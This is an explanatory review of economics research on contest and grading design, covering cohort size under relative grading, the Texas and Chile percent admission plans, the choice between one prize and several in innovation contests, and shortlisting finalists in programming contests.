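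In the published version, *A classroom experiment on effort allocation under relative grading* (2018), Brownback kept the main finding that larger cohorts increased effort among all but the weakest students.

### Misjudging the competition

Students who were likely to fail in a cohort of 100 worked harder there than in a cohort of 10. Brownback suggests this was because many students did not realise how strong their classmates were. The course was usually the first advanced one that economics students took, and weaker students tended not to enrol. A student who expected the same mix of people as in introductory courses would overestimate her own rank. Economists call beliefs "cursed" when people fail to consider what others' choices reveal about them, in this case the choice to take the course.

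To see how much this could explain, Brownback used five years of grades from the university's introductory courses. A student with a grade average of 2.24 would have been at the 30th percentile in those courses, but was at about the 10th in the advanced course. If students believed they were still competing against the same mix of students as in the introductory courses, the model's crossing point would fall to 2.14. Fewer than 10 percent of the class were below that, so nearly everyone should have favoured the larger cohort.

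This is much closer to what happened, but the best estimate of the actual crossing point was 1.81. Some students seem to have been too optimistic even allowing for the mistake about their classmates. General overconfidence or a failure to learn from earlier quiz results would have this effect. Students may instead dislike falling short of a result they expect, and so put extra work into the quiz they feel they are losing. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

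Brownback did rule out some other explanations. Attitudes to risk did not vary with grades, and the pattern was similar for men and women. Weak students also seem to have understood the incentives. Those below the cut were more likely than those above it to say they preferred the smaller cohort, and the weakest students responded to it most strongly.

These mistakes make large cohorts more attractive to a teacher than the theory suggests. Grading several classes on one curve should raise total effort, and weak students should cut their effort less than they would if they judged their chances correctly. A teacher who mainly wants to motivate the weakest students could instead grade a large class in small groups. Telling students where they rank might help them spend their time better, but Brownback notes that it could also reduce total effort.

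### Two classroom tests that found little

Cohort size made little difference in a larger experiment at the University of California, Santa Barbara. More than 2,300 students in economics classes took a ten-question quiz for money. Some received 50 cents for each correct answer. Others competed in groups of two, six or ten, where the top half received $1 for each correct answer. This varied the cohort size while keeping the pass rate at 50 percent.

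*Competition and Academic Performance* (Bedard and Fischer, 2017) reported no evidence that students' response to competition depended on group size. A later version, *Does the Response to Competition Depend on Perceived Ability?* (Bedard and Fischer, 2019), reported "only limited evidence". That evidence came from groups of six or ten with a single winner, where the chance of winning also falls as the group grows.

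With the pass rate held constant, students who expected a grade below an A scored 0.16 standard deviations lower in pairs than on the flat rate, and 0.26 lower in the larger groups. The drop was bigger in the larger groups, as the model predicts for weaker students, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Among students who expected an A, competition had no clear effect in pairs or in the larger groups.

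These results contradict Brownback's less directly than they seem to. Bedard and Fischer measured scores, and Brownback found no effect on scores either. Bedard and Fischer also compared different students with one another, which makes a small effect harder to detect than comparing the same student on two quizzes. Their increase in group size, from 2 people to 6 or 10, was also smaller than Brownback's, from 10 to 100.

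Bedard and Fischer's clearest finding was that competition itself lowered the scores of students who expected less than an A, by 16 to 33 percent of a standard deviation. Most students, 62 percent, expected an A in their current course, although only 18 percent had earned one in intermediate microeconomics. Students who had earned lower grades but still expected an A showed no clear drop when they had to compete. As in Brownback's class, optimism seems to have protected weaker students from discouragement. The drop among students with low expectations disappeared when Bedard and Fischer replaced the economics questions with arithmetic, so it may depend on the kind of task.

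An experiment at the University of Amsterdam tested the effect of grading on a curve. In 2013, 529 students registered for a second-year economics course, and a randomly chosen half were graded on a curve for the midterm exam, while the other half were graded by fixed standards. In *Does Relative Grading Help Male Students?* (2014), Czibor, Onderstal and colleagues report average scores of 19.37 out of 30 with the curve and 19.20 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Preparation time hardly differed. They found some sign that men did better on a curve, mainly in the more selective English-language programme, but the published version of the paper (2020) reports no significant effect on men or on students who liked competition.

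Czibor and colleagues think that most of these students cared little about getting a high grade, so V in the basic rule was small. The Dutch call this satisfaction with a six out of ten *zesjescultuur*. By the midterm, 148 students had done well enough to pass just by turning up to the final exam. Their average score then fell from 23.4 to 19.2, while other students' scores fell by about one point. Some of that drop was probably a return to normal after a lucky midterm, but it also fits the basic rule, which says that extra effort earns nothing once a pass is certain.

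The size of the course is another reason to expect little difference between a curve and a fixed standard. With hundreds of students on the same curve, the score needed for a given grade is fairly predictable, so the two can create almost the same incentives. In a seminar of ten, that score would be much harder to predict, so the incentives could be very different.

### The top tenth of every Texas high school

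Since the late 1990s, Texas has guaranteed places at its public universities to students who graduate in the top 10 percent of their high school class. A 2009 amendment allowed the University of Texas at Austin to limit these students to 75 percent of its first-year places for Texans. The law applies the same percentile cut to schools of very different sizes. Brownback gives the examples of Plano East, with 6,015 students, and Valentine, with 9.

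If every school's students were a random draw from the state, a student at the 95th percentile would almost certainly qualify in a graduating class of 500, but would have only a 63 percent chance in a class of 10, where one student qualifies. A student at the 80th percentile would have practically no chance in the large class and a 13 percent chance in the small one. If students behaved as the model predicts, the law would motivate students just above the cutoff more in big schools and lower-ranked students more in small schools.

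That prediction assumes students don't know how able their rivals are. This is reasonable for random cohorts in an online course, but not for a village school where ten people have shared a classroom for years. If everyone there knows who will come first, the law gives nobody much reason to work, and the contest is closer to Siegel's model than to Andreoni and Brownback's. Schools also differ in results as well as size. A student can more easily reach the top 10 percent at a school with weak results, so the law gives families a reason to choose a less competitive one.

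A clear cutoff may also encourage students to apply. NBER's *Effects of Texas' Top Ten Percent College Admissions Plan*, a summary of work by the economist Adam Kapor, notes that vague admission criteria may deter applicants who are unsure whether they meet them. Texans in the top 10 percent know they meet the criterion.

Black, Denning and Rothstein found that the law made top students at schools that had rarely sent anyone to the state's flagship university more likely to enrol in college and to graduate. There was also some evidence that these students earned more seven to nine years after college. Students below the top at traditional feeder schools went to less selective colleges, but they were no less likely to graduate and earned no less. These are effects of admission, so they don't show whether the law made anyone study harder at school.

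### Chile's top 15 percent

Chile provides better evidence on effort, because the government randomly chose which schools would join its percent plan first. The plan, called PACE, guarantees a selective college place to students in the top 15 percent of their class at disadvantaged high schools. Tincani, Kosse and Miglino (2026), in *Beliefs and the Incentive Effects of Preferential College Admissions*, followed 9,006 students at 128 schools, half of which were in the plan. The students' test scores were 1.4 standard deviations below those of typical college entrants.

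PACE raised enrolment in selective colleges by 3.0 percentage points, an increase of 35 percent. Five years after high school, the share of students who had graduated or were still enrolled was 1.5 percentage points higher. But the plan also lowered study effort and achievement at school by about 0.1 standard deviations. The enrolment gains went almost entirely to students who had been in the top 15 percent before the plan began, while effort fell among students at all levels of achievement.

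Students' effort fell under the percentile cut of 15 percent, although the cut should have given many of them more reason to work by bringing college within reach of those who had little chance through the national exam. Tincani and colleagues attribute the fall to what students believed. Students overestimated both their ability and their rank, and effort fell most among those who thought they were well above the cut, because the plan seemed to guarantee them a place without further work. They also expected to do well in college whatever they did at school.

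Optimism had different effects in San Diego and Chile because it led students to different beliefs about where they stood relative to the cut. In Brownback's San Diego class, a student who was actually well below the cut could believe she was near it, where extra effort is more likely to decide whether she passes. In Chile, students could believe they were already well above it, where extra effort adds little.

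Tincani and colleagues built a model of students' choices to estimate the effect of changing these beliefs. If students everywhere judged their chances correctly, PACE would slightly increase effort. But correcting the beliefs only of students in the plan would reduce their effort further, because they would also learn that they were less likely to finish college than they had thought. The estimates suggest it would be better to tell students only that work at school will help them succeed in college, and not to correct their other hopeful beliefs. This would limit the loss of effort without reducing enrolment.

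In the model, passing more people would bring more students into college and eventually produce more graduates. Beyond 15 percent, however, the plan would add more dropouts than students on track to graduate.

PACE makes it harder to change schools for a better rank, since students must spend their last two years at a participating school. But classmates still compete for places, which can discourage them from helping one another. Ozer (2025), in *Strategic Interactions and Peer Learning in Contests*, studied this with more than 1,200 students at ten Turkish high schools. The students used a website for ten days to prepare for an exam, either alone or with a partner they could message. They faced no, moderate or intense competition for prizes.

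With moderate competition, students in pairs were 17 percent more active on the website than those working alone. With intense competition, students working alone were about 30 percent more active, and those in pairs sent the fewest messages. In the exam, pairs under intense competition scored about 0.3 standard deviations lower than students who faced the same competition alone. Partners of similar ability, who are most likely to be rivals for the same place, also interacted less when they had to compete.

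A larger cohort should weaken this rivalry. In a class of 10 with one place, a student may lose her own place by helping a friend. In a class of 500 with 50 places, the friend is one of hundreds of rivals, so helping her will rarely affect whether the student gets a place.

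## An innovation contest with one prize or several

An organiser with a fixed prize budget can give it all to the best entrant or split it among several entrants. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, tested both options in a software contest run with Thermo Fisher Scientific, a large life sciences company. Half the entrants competed for one prize of $15,000, and the other half for ten smaller prizes with the same total. The single prize made submissions more novel but hardly changed their number.

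### A weekend hackathon in Baja California

The contest took place online over a weekend in April 2019 and was open to adults living in the Mexican state of Baja California. Entrants had 54 hours to build software that would give small clinics and laboratories access to expensive medical equipment. Of the 132 entrants, 93 were individuals and 39 were teams of two or three.

Graff Zivin and Lyons randomly divided them into two groups of 66, and entrants competed only within their own group. In one group, the best submission won $15,000, about 79 percent of a year's income for a software developer in Mexico. In the other, the top four won $6,000, $3,000, $1,500 and $900, and the next six won $600 each. Three judges scored each submission on novelty and four other criteria, without knowing which group it came from.

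| Outcome | Ten prizes | One prize | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants who submitted a project | 30 percent | 33 percent | 71 percent |
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 2.43 | 2.78 | 23 percent |
| Novelty (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.21 | 4 percent |

The groups clearly differed on only one of the five criteria, novelty, which was also the only one on which Graff Zivin and Lyons had expected a difference. The best work in both groups was good, and both winning entries included a fully working platform.

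Teams seemed to respond more than individuals to the number of prizes. The reported rates imply that 14 of 20 teams submitted a project when there was one prize and 9 of 19 when there were ten. Among people working alone, 8 of 46 submitted when there was one prize and 11 of 47 when there were ten. Graff Zivin and Lyons conclude that a single prize gets more output from teams, but with so few teams the difference could easily be due to chance.

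They attribute the extra novelty to risk-taking, since a safe, respectable entry is unlikely to come first but has a better chance of winning one of ten prizes. But people who were more willing to gamble in a survey question did not respond more strongly to the single prize. Riskier projects should also have varied more in quality, yet the published standard errors imply a standard deviation in overall quality of about 0.7 under one prize and 0.9 under ten, although 42 submissions are too few to settle the matter. The novelty could instead have come from harder work on each project, but the experiment did not measure that effort.

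### One prize of $100 or ten of $10

In *The Creativity Contest*, Bol, LaViers and Sandvik measured effort in an experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. They invited 941 experienced workers to suggest new attention checks, which are survey questions meant to catch people who are not reading carefully. The workers had a week and could submit up to five ideas a day. Half competed for one prize of $100 and half for ten prizes of $10. Within each group, half were told that other workers would judge the ideas, and half were told that researchers who run surveys would judge them. In fact, both panels scored every idea.

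The contest with ten prizes drew 276 ideas from 123 people, compared with 251 ideas from 105 people for the single prize. Roughly 26 percent of those invited took part when there were ten prizes and 22 percent when there was one, a gap that could be due to chance. After leaving out one person who sent 26 ideas, Bol and colleagues found that ten prizes brought in a statistically significant increase in ideas per person invited, about one extra idea for every six to eight people.

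With ten prizes, however, scores for novelty and overall creativity were about 8 percent lower, while usefulness hardly changed. The gap in novelty was wider among the top 25 ideas from each contest than among all the ideas. This would not have happened if the single prize had only put off people with weak ideas, so it seems to have improved the best work as well.

People competing for ten prizes also reported spending about 3.5 minutes less on each idea, found the ideas easier to think of, and wrote 66 fewer characters per idea. The average idea took about 11 minutes and ran to 308 characters. These figures imply that people spent roughly 55 hours in total on ideas for the single prize and 44 hours on ideas for the ten prizes, even though the ten prizes drew more ideas. The times are people's own rough estimates, but they suggest that effort can explain at least some of the difference in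 novelty.

Bol and colleagues recommend one large prize for a firm that wants a breakthrough, and several small ones for a firm that wants many modest improvements.

### Galton's £100

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how to divide £100 between the first and second prizes in a competition. He proposed a ratio of three to one, but never stated what the organiser wanted to achieve. Moldovanu and Sela (2000), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, studied this question for an organiser who wants the largest total effort. In their all-pay contest, entrants know their own ability but not their rivals'.

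One of their examples has three entrants. Each entrant's cost per unit of effort is equally likely to be any value between 0.5 and 1, and abler entrants have lower costs. The table applies their formulas to a prize budget of 1,000.

| Cost of a unit of effort | Effort with one prize of 1,000 | Effort with two prizes of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ablest) | 1,545 | 614 |
| 0.6 | 887 | 578 |
| 0.7 | 453 | 487 |
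| 0.8 | 185 | 354 |
| 0.9 | 43 | 189 |
| Average over all entrants | 455 | 386 |

Splitting the budget makes weaker entrants work harder, because they have a better chance of finishing second than first. But the most able entrants work less, since first place is now worth less and second place still pays 500. On average, effort falls by 15 percent. Moldovanu and Sela prove that a single prize is best, whatever the distribution of ability, if the cost of effort is linear (each extra unit costs the same) or concave (each extra unit costs less than the one before).

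Most people find that work gets harder the longer it goes on, which makes the cost of effort convex. Moldovanu and Sela mention the economist Avinash Dixit, who offers $20 at the end of his game theory course to the student who claps the longest. They call the pain of clapping "a highly convex function" of its duration and recommend several prizes.

When costs are convex, the ablest entrants already work at a level where the marginal cost of effort is high, so they cut back relatively little when the first prize shrinks. Weaker entrants work less and face a lower marginal cost, so they increase their effort by more. In the example above, if effort e costs e² multiplied by the entrant's cost parameter, the best split gives about 63 percent to the winner and 37 percent to the runner-up, which raises average effort by about 4 percent compared with a single prize. Two equal prizes do almost as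 well, so an organiser who wants a simple pass-or-fail format would lose very little average effort.

When costs are convex, several prizes can be better than one, but whether they are also depends on how many entrants there are and how their abilities vary. In this example, two prizes remain better even if the organiser can charge an entry fee to keep weak entrants out, because the best fee for a one-prize contest is zero.

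### Entrants of equal ability

The case for sharing is stronger when entrants are equally able and know it. Fang, Noe and Strack (2020), in *Turning Up the Heat*, show that when costs are convex, more unequal prizes always reduce effort in such a contest. Effort is therefore highest when everyone gets the same prize except the person who comes last, who gets nothing.

When equal entrants compete in an all-pay contest, the total cost of their effort equals, on average, the whole value of the prizes. With three entrants and a budget of 1, each bears an average cost of one third, however the organiser divides the budget among the top two, but the split affects how much their effort varies. With a single prize, entrants sometimes do almost nothing and sometimes work extremely hard. When costs are convex, this variation lowers the average effort they produce for the same average cost. If effort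 e costs e², average effort is 0.50 with one prize and 0.56 with two equal ones. With linear costs, variation doesn't lower average effort, so the split makes no difference to it.

With linear costs and known, equal abilities, any division of the prize money among all places but the last is equally good. In Moldovanu and Sela's model, where ability can take any value in a range, linear costs make a single prize the only best choice. Baranski and Goel (2025), in *The effect of competition in contests*, show that a single prize is also best when entrants can be one of a few types, if every entrant's type comes from the same distribution. Some economists had suspected that several prizes might be best in this case. The result holds for linear or concave costs as soon as there is any uncertainty about ability.

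Their result concerns money moved to first place, whereas moving money from third place to second can raise or lower effort. With two types of entrant and linear costs, it tends to lower effort when able entrants are rare, because it takes away a prize that weak entrants had a realistic chance of winning.

Costs may also be convex over some levels of effort and concave over others, for example if a project is slow to start, then easy, then exhausting. *Choosing your own luck*, a paper on contests in which entrants can also gamble, notes that the best scheme may then be neither a single prize nor equal prizes for everyone except the last-place entrant.

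Risk aversion is another reason to share the budget, since a risk-averse person gains most from the first few hundred dollars. *Performance-Maximizing Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2017) finds that in contests with many risk-averse entrants, the best scheme typically has many prizes that get gradually smaller down the ranking. This is closer to the ten-prize scheme in Baja California than to a pass-or-fail contest.

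### How luck changes the answer

Luck can affect the ranking in a hackathon, because judges may disagree or a promising design may turn out not to work. The contest is then a noisy tournament, and the shape of the cost of effort no longer determines how many prizes are best. Convex costs penalise variation in effort, but equally able entrants in a noisy tournament all choose the same effort. The organiser only has to make an extra unit of effort as valuable as possible to entrants.

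Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, show how to do this. Suppose n equally able entrants do not mind risk, and the best m of them share a budget B equally. In equilibrium, their effort e\* satisfies

$$c'(e^*) = \frac{B}{n}\, E\left[h(X_{m+1})\right]$$

Here X with subscript m + 1 is the luck of the best loser, the entrant who just misses a prize. The hazard rate h, from the promotion case, is how likely a draw above a given level is to be only just above it. E is the average over all possible draws. With one prize, the best loser is the runner-up, whose luck is very good, and each added prize moves the best loser further down the ranking. The organiser should therefore put the boundary between winners and losers where the hazard rate is highest.

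If the hazard rate rises with luck, as it does for a bell curve, a single prize is best. If the hazard rate falls throughout, the organiser should reward everyone except the last entrant. If luck follows an exponential distribution, the hazard rate is constant, and any division of the prize money works equally well as long as the last entrant gets nothing.

For example, suppose luck follows a heavy-tailed distribution in which one draw in ten is at least ten times the smallest possible draw, and one in a hundred is at least a hundred times the smallest. With ten entrants, an extra unit of effort is worth five times as much to each entrant when nine of them share the budget as when one takes it all.

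Many realistic distributions have a hazard rate that rises and then falls. For these, the best number of winners is often somewhere in the middle, and it grows with the size of the cohort. Drugov and Ryvkin give one example with ten entrants in which three winners are best, and another with a heavier tail in which four or five are best. When good and bad luck are symmetric, fewer than half the entrants should win.

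### The pass rate in a large cohort

The calculation is simpler in a very large cohort. If a share p of entrants pass, the luck needed to pass is practically certain in advance. Call it t. With a fixed prize V for each winner, the basic rule says that an extra unit of effort is worth V multiplied by f(t), the density of luck at the cut. With a fixed budget of b per entrant, each winner gets b/p, so the value is

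$$\frac{b\,f(t)}{p} = b\,\frac{f(t)}{1-F(t)} = b\,h(t)$$

because the share who pass, p, is the share whose luck exceeds t.

The table compares luck drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and luck drawn from a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2. The Pareto distribution is often used to describe incomes and city sizes. With this tail index, the share of draws above x is 1/x², so one draw in a hundred is at least ten times the smallest. Each winner gets 1 in the fixed-prize columns, and the budget is 1 per entrant in the others.

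| Share who pass | Bell curve, fixed prize | Bell curve, fixed budget | Pareto, fixed prize | Pareto, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.175 | 0.19 | 1.71 | 1.90 |
| 50 percent | 0.399 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 10 percent | 0.175 | 1.75 | 0.063 | 0.63 |
| 1 percent | 0.027 | 2.67 | 0.002 | 0.20 |

If luck follows a bell curve and each winner gets a fixed prize, incentives are strongest when half the entrants pass, as with a fixed pass mark. If a fixed budget is split among the winners instead, the organiser should let very few pass. Cutting the pass rate from 10 percent to 1 percent makes each prize ten times as large but makes entrants only about seven times less likely to be close to the cut, where effort can affect the result, so incentives get stronger.

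Under Pareto luck, the same change makes people about 32 times less likely to be near the cut, because the best draws are so far apart, and a tenfold prize cannot make up for that. With a fixed budget, the value of extra effort is twice the square root of p, so it rises as more people pass.

The example assumes that everyone takes part. With a fixed budget, entrants win 1 on average whatever the pass rate, so making them work harder leaves them worse off. If effort e costs e²/2, then under the bell curve with a 1 percent pass rate each entrant would choose an effort of 2.67. That would cost about 3.6, more than the average winnings, so they would do better not to enter. With ten times as much luck, each figure in the bell-curve columns is a tenth as large and the cost falls to about 0.04, so they would take part.

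### Why the hackathon entrants responded so little

Theory therefore gives no single prediction for the hackathon. A weekend of programming is tiring, which suggests convex costs and favours splitting the prize. Uncertainty about rivals' abilities favours a single prize. Luck in the judges' rankings could favour either, and nobody measured it. These forces may have roughly cancelled out, but the experiment was too small to show that they did.

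The submission rate was 3 percentage points higher with one prize, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 13 points lower to 19 points higher. In the all-pay examples above, effort differed by 4 to 15 percent. If submissions responded in the same proportion, a rate of 30 percent would change by at most 5 points. An experiment would need about 1,400 entrants in each group to have a good chance of detecting that, and this one had 66. It was also too small to reliably detect a gap of 4 points, like the one in participation on Mechanical Turk.

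Submitting a project is also a crude measure of effort, since a two-page description counted the same as a finished platform. The models are about how hard people work, and someone who would have submitted anyway could have worked several hours longer for a single prize without changing the submission rate. Graff Zivin and Lyons also found that 52 percent of entrants registered on the contest's website, a step short of submitting, when there was one prize and 46 percent when there were ten, again too close to distinguish.

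The two schemes were also more alike than the number of prizes suggests. In the ten-prize group, first place still received 40 percent of the money, and the top two together received 60 percent. Ten equal prizes of $1,500 would have been a stronger test.

People signed up before they knew how the organisers would divide the money. This made the comparison fair, because the same kinds of people ended up in both groups, but it meant the experiment could not measure how the division affects who enters, which is one of the main ways prizes can matter. In a survey after the deadline, most entrants in both groups, including the eventual winner of the $15,000, said they would have preferred several prizes. Some of them might not have signed up if the organisers had advertised a single prize.

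Kireyev (2020), in *Markets for ideas*, studied contests with voluntary entry by fitting a model to data from a platform where advertisers ask the public for ideas. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *The secret to successful crowdsourcing contests*, the data covered 181 contests between 2011 and 2015, with 8,875 participants. His simulations suggest that sponsors would have done better to offer more prizes while limiting how many each person could win. Without a limit, a strong participant who submits several ideas can take several prizes, which leaves less for everyone else to compete for. Nobody tested the model's predictions by changing the prizes at random.

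Money may not have been the main reason people entered the Baja California contest. The budget came to about $227 per entrant in each group, for a weekend's work. Thermo Fisher hoped to recruit from the contest, and Graff Zivin and Lyons's sign-up survey listed possible reasons to take part that included exposure to the company, learning new skills, having fun and building a CV. Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026), a guide to research on innovation prizes, describes non-financial incentives as important drivers of performance. If a good entry could lead to a job, the value of doing well was much the same in both groups, and how the organisers split the cash mattered less.

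The Mechanical Turk workers had less to gain besides the money, and they changed how long they spent on each idea when the prizes changed. But that experiment also had more people and better measures of effort, so its clearer results do not show that other motives explain the weak response in Baja California. A larger hackathon that recorded hours worked and announced the prizes before people signed up could separate these explanations.

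## Programming contests that admit only a shortlist

An organiser with a fixed prize budget can also choose how many people compete for it. A company whose online programming contest attracts hundreds of registrants can let them all compete or admit only a shortlist. A shortlist saves the cost of judging weak entries. In theory it can also make the people on it work harder, but the organiser might miss the best idea by leaving out the person who would have had it.

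### The advice to admit two

Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, studied contests where a sponsor offers a fixed prize for the most valuable innovation. Sponsors use such contests when they cannot observe researchers' work and a court cannot verify the quality of the result, so an ordinary research contract would not work. Taylor concluded that the sponsor should limit entry, because each researcher does less work as the number of contestants grows.

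Fullerton and McAfee (1999) and Che and Gale (2003) found that the best number of contestants can be just two. A lone contestant has little reason to try, and a second provides competition, but each additional contestant lowers everyone's chance of winning.

Set-up costs are another reason to keep the field small. Suppose each team has to spend 100 on equipment and 10 on each experiment, and the sponsor wants 20 experiments in total. Two teams would spend 400 altogether, while ten would spend 1,200 for the same 20 experiments. The sponsor ultimately pays for the extra equipment, because teams will not enter unless the prize is large enough to cover their costs on average.

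Many sponsors instead let anyone enter. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, mention the Netflix Prize for better film recommendations, which drew submissions from 5,169 people and teams. They also note that in 1418 Florence invited anyone to propose a way to build its cathedral's dome. Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker, won. A shortlist of experienced builders might have left him out.

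### Fuller rooms on TopCoder

Boudreau and colleagues used data from TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to write algorithms, to test the effect of extra rivals. In its regular contests, programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems. TopCoder split entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people and ranked them within each room. A correct program earned more points the faster its author wrote it.

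The data cover 645 problems set between 2001 and 2007. Several rooms of contestants worked on each problem at once, giving 9,661 small contests. Rooms varied in size because the number of entrants rarely divided evenly and some people who signed up did not appear. Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms with the same problem and adjusted for differences in contestants' skill ratings.

Each extra rival lowered the average score in a room by about 4.6 points, so going from 15 people to 20 would lower it by about 23 points, or 8 percent of the typical average. The drop was the same in scores from before the stage in which contestants could earn points by finding flaws in one another's programs. A fuller room might have lowered scores in that stage even if everyone tried just as hard. The drop was also at least as large in contests without cash prizes, where people competed for rank and reputation.

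The best score in the room fell by 0.9 points per extra rival, which is not statistically different from zero. The effect differed between two kinds of problem. About half the problems each belonged to a single area of programming or mathematics and had a standard solution method. In one, contestants had to work out how many playing cards it would take to build a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table, and 82 percent of submissions were correct. Other problems combined several areas, and contestants could not easily tell which approach would work. One of these, about passing and shooting in basketball, drew on geometry, graph theory and general mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 47 solved it.

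| Kind of problem | Change in average score per extra rival | Change in best score per extra rival |
|---|---|---|
| Single area | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several areas | −2.3 | +2.2 |
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 |

Boudreau and colleagues conclude that organisers should open a contest to everyone only if the problem is highly uncertain. The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant, but the gain of 2.2 points may not be real, because the published standard errors imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −1.6 to 5.9. The evidence that extra rivals do less harm on uncertain problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help. Because 99 percent of the rooms held between 15 and 20 people, the study provides little evidence about whether to admit two people or two hundred.

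In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti studied 2,775 people in 755 algorithm contests with random assignment. Most contestants did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better.

### Less effort but more attempts

Extra contestants weaken incentives, but they also add independent attempts, and the organiser may need only one to succeed. Suppose each result is effort plus luck, and luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. The luckiest of 15 contestants is on average 17.4 points above the mean, and the luckiest of 20 is 18.7 points above it. Five more contestants therefore improve the best entry by an average of 1.3 points if effort stays the same. If the standard deviation is 100, the gain is 13 points.

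If the five newcomers lead everyone to cut back by 5 points' worth of effort, the best entry gets 3.7 points worse in the first case and 8 points better in the second. This is why a larger field works better for uncertain problems.

Uncertainty also seems to have limited the drop in effort on TopCoder, since average scores fell less on problems that combined several areas. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that people may see a contest as more evenly matched when they can't tell who will win, which could keep them trying.

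### Announcing the cut-off

ChatGPT's release in 2022 gave organisers a new reason to consider shortlists. *When Everyone Can Submit* reports that competition then rose sharply on Kaggle, which hosts data-science contests, and on the freelancing site Freelancer. People can now use language models to produce code, designs and text quickly, so organisers have many more entries to judge. The paper cites this increase as its motivation, but its model applies to any contest in which the organiser can rank people before they compete.

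In the model, n people register. Each knows their own ability, x, but only the distribution, F, of other people's abilities. The organiser sees everyone's ability, admits the m most able as finalists, and announces the cut-off, y, the ability of the best person it turned away. Finalists then choose how well to perform, and the best performance wins. A performance of e takes a finalist e/x in effort, so a person with twice the ability can produce the same work with half the effort.

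The announcement changes what finalists believe about one another. Before it, a rival could have had any ability. Afterwards, every finalist knows that the others are above y, and nothing else about them. The chance that a particular rival's ability is below x becomes

$$P(x) = \frac{F(x) - F(y)}{1 - F(y)}$$

This is the original distribution with everything below the cut-off removed, which statisticians call a truncated distribution.

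In equilibrium abler finalists perform better, so a finalist of ability x beats all m − 1 others with probability P(x) to the power m − 1. By the same reasoning as in the two-bidder contest described earlier, a finalist's performance with a single prize V is

$$b(x) = V\int_y^x t\,(m-1)\,P(t)^{m-2}\,p(t)\,dt$$

where p is the density of the truncated distribution. The terms after t give the rise in the chance of winning from performing like someone slightly abler. The factor t appears because abler people get more performance for the same cost.

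Suppose ability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the prize is 1,000, and the organiser admits two finalists and announces a cut-off of 0.8. A finalist with an ability of 0.9 has an even chance of winning. She produces a performance of 425, which costs her 472, slightly less than the 500 she wins on average. A finalist with an ability of 1 produces 900, while one just above the cut-off produces almost nothing.

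### Why two finalists give the best single entry

When very many people register, the cut-off is close to the highest possible ability, so the finalists are almost equally able. If that highest ability is 1 and the prize is 1,000, a finalist's performance is 1,000 times her chance of winning.

With two finalists, each one's performance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1,000, as in the all-pay contest between equal entrants, and the better performance averages 667. With m finalists, the best performance averages 1,000 × m/(2m − 1).

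| Number of finalists | Average best performance | Average total performance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 667 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 556 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 526 | 1,000 |
| Everyone | 500 | 1,000 |

The best performance with two finalists is thus 4/3 of what it would be in an open contest. A shorter list concentrates the same total work in fewer people, because each of m finalists has, on average, a 1/m chance of winning and so produces 1,000/m.

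The shortlist does not change the total in smaller cohorts either. With one prize, the total always equals the prize multiplied by the average ability of the second most able registrant. In this model, therefore, the only benefit of a shortlist to an organiser who wants many good entries is having fewer to judge.

A single prize is best whether the aim is to raise the best performance or the total. With three finalists in the large cohort, replacing one prize of 1,000 with two of 500 lowers the average best performance from 600 to 450. The change hardly affects the total, which then depends on the third most able registrant instead of the second.

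### What the organiser has to know

The model's most demanding assumption is that the organiser can rank everyone's ability before the contest starts. *When Everyone Can Submit* cites Kaggle, where organisers can look at registrants' past results. It also simulates an imperfect ranking that gives true ability 60 percent of the weight and random noise 40 percent. A contest between the two highest-ranked people still produced a better top performance than an open contest for all three ability distributions tested.

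Real ratings may have worse problems than random noise. A talented newcomer has no record, and someone who is good at one kind of task may have a high rating that is a poor guide to how they would do at another. An organiser could hold a qualifying round instead, but the model leaves out the effort registrants would have to spend on it.

The results also require effort to rise linearly with performance. If work gets harder the longer it goes on, the same total output takes more effort when only two people produce it, and a longer shortlist might produce more in total.

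The proofs that two finalists are best and that the gain is one third apply to a cohort that grows without limit. When ability is uniformly distributed, two finalists are best for a cohort of any size, but the formulas give a smaller gain, 23 percent with 10 registrants and 32 percent with 100. With some other distributions, two is not always best. In one example, 99 percent of people have very low ability and 1 percent are exceptional, and three or four finalists produce a better top performance in medium-sized cohorts. According to the paper, this is because a cut-off that admits only two sometimes reveals that the other finalist is exceptional too, and the strongest finalist does less once she is certain of her rival's ability.

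The final also involves no luck, so the most able finalist always wins and extra attempts have no value. On TopCoder's less predictable problems, extra attempts seem to have made up for at least part of the lost effort. The case for two finalists is therefore strongest for routine work, where past results are a good guide to who will do well.

### Keeping the cut-off secret

*Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, models a contest in which finalists learn only that the organiser has admitted them. Each finalist's own ability then affects what she should believe about her rivals, a complication that announcing the cut-off removes. With ten registrants and two finalists, for example, a finalist at the 90th percentile of ability has an even chance of being the abler of the two, while one at the median has only a 10 percent chance, because the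 other finalist could be anyone above her.

With a secret cut-off, the paper again recommends two finalists and one prize to get the best individual effort. For total effort, it recommends a much longer shortlist, with equal prizes for every finalist except the last. The best length depends on how ability varies, but in a large cohort it never exceeds about 32 percent of registrants. A contest with 1,000 registrants could therefore have up to 316 finalists and 315 prizes.

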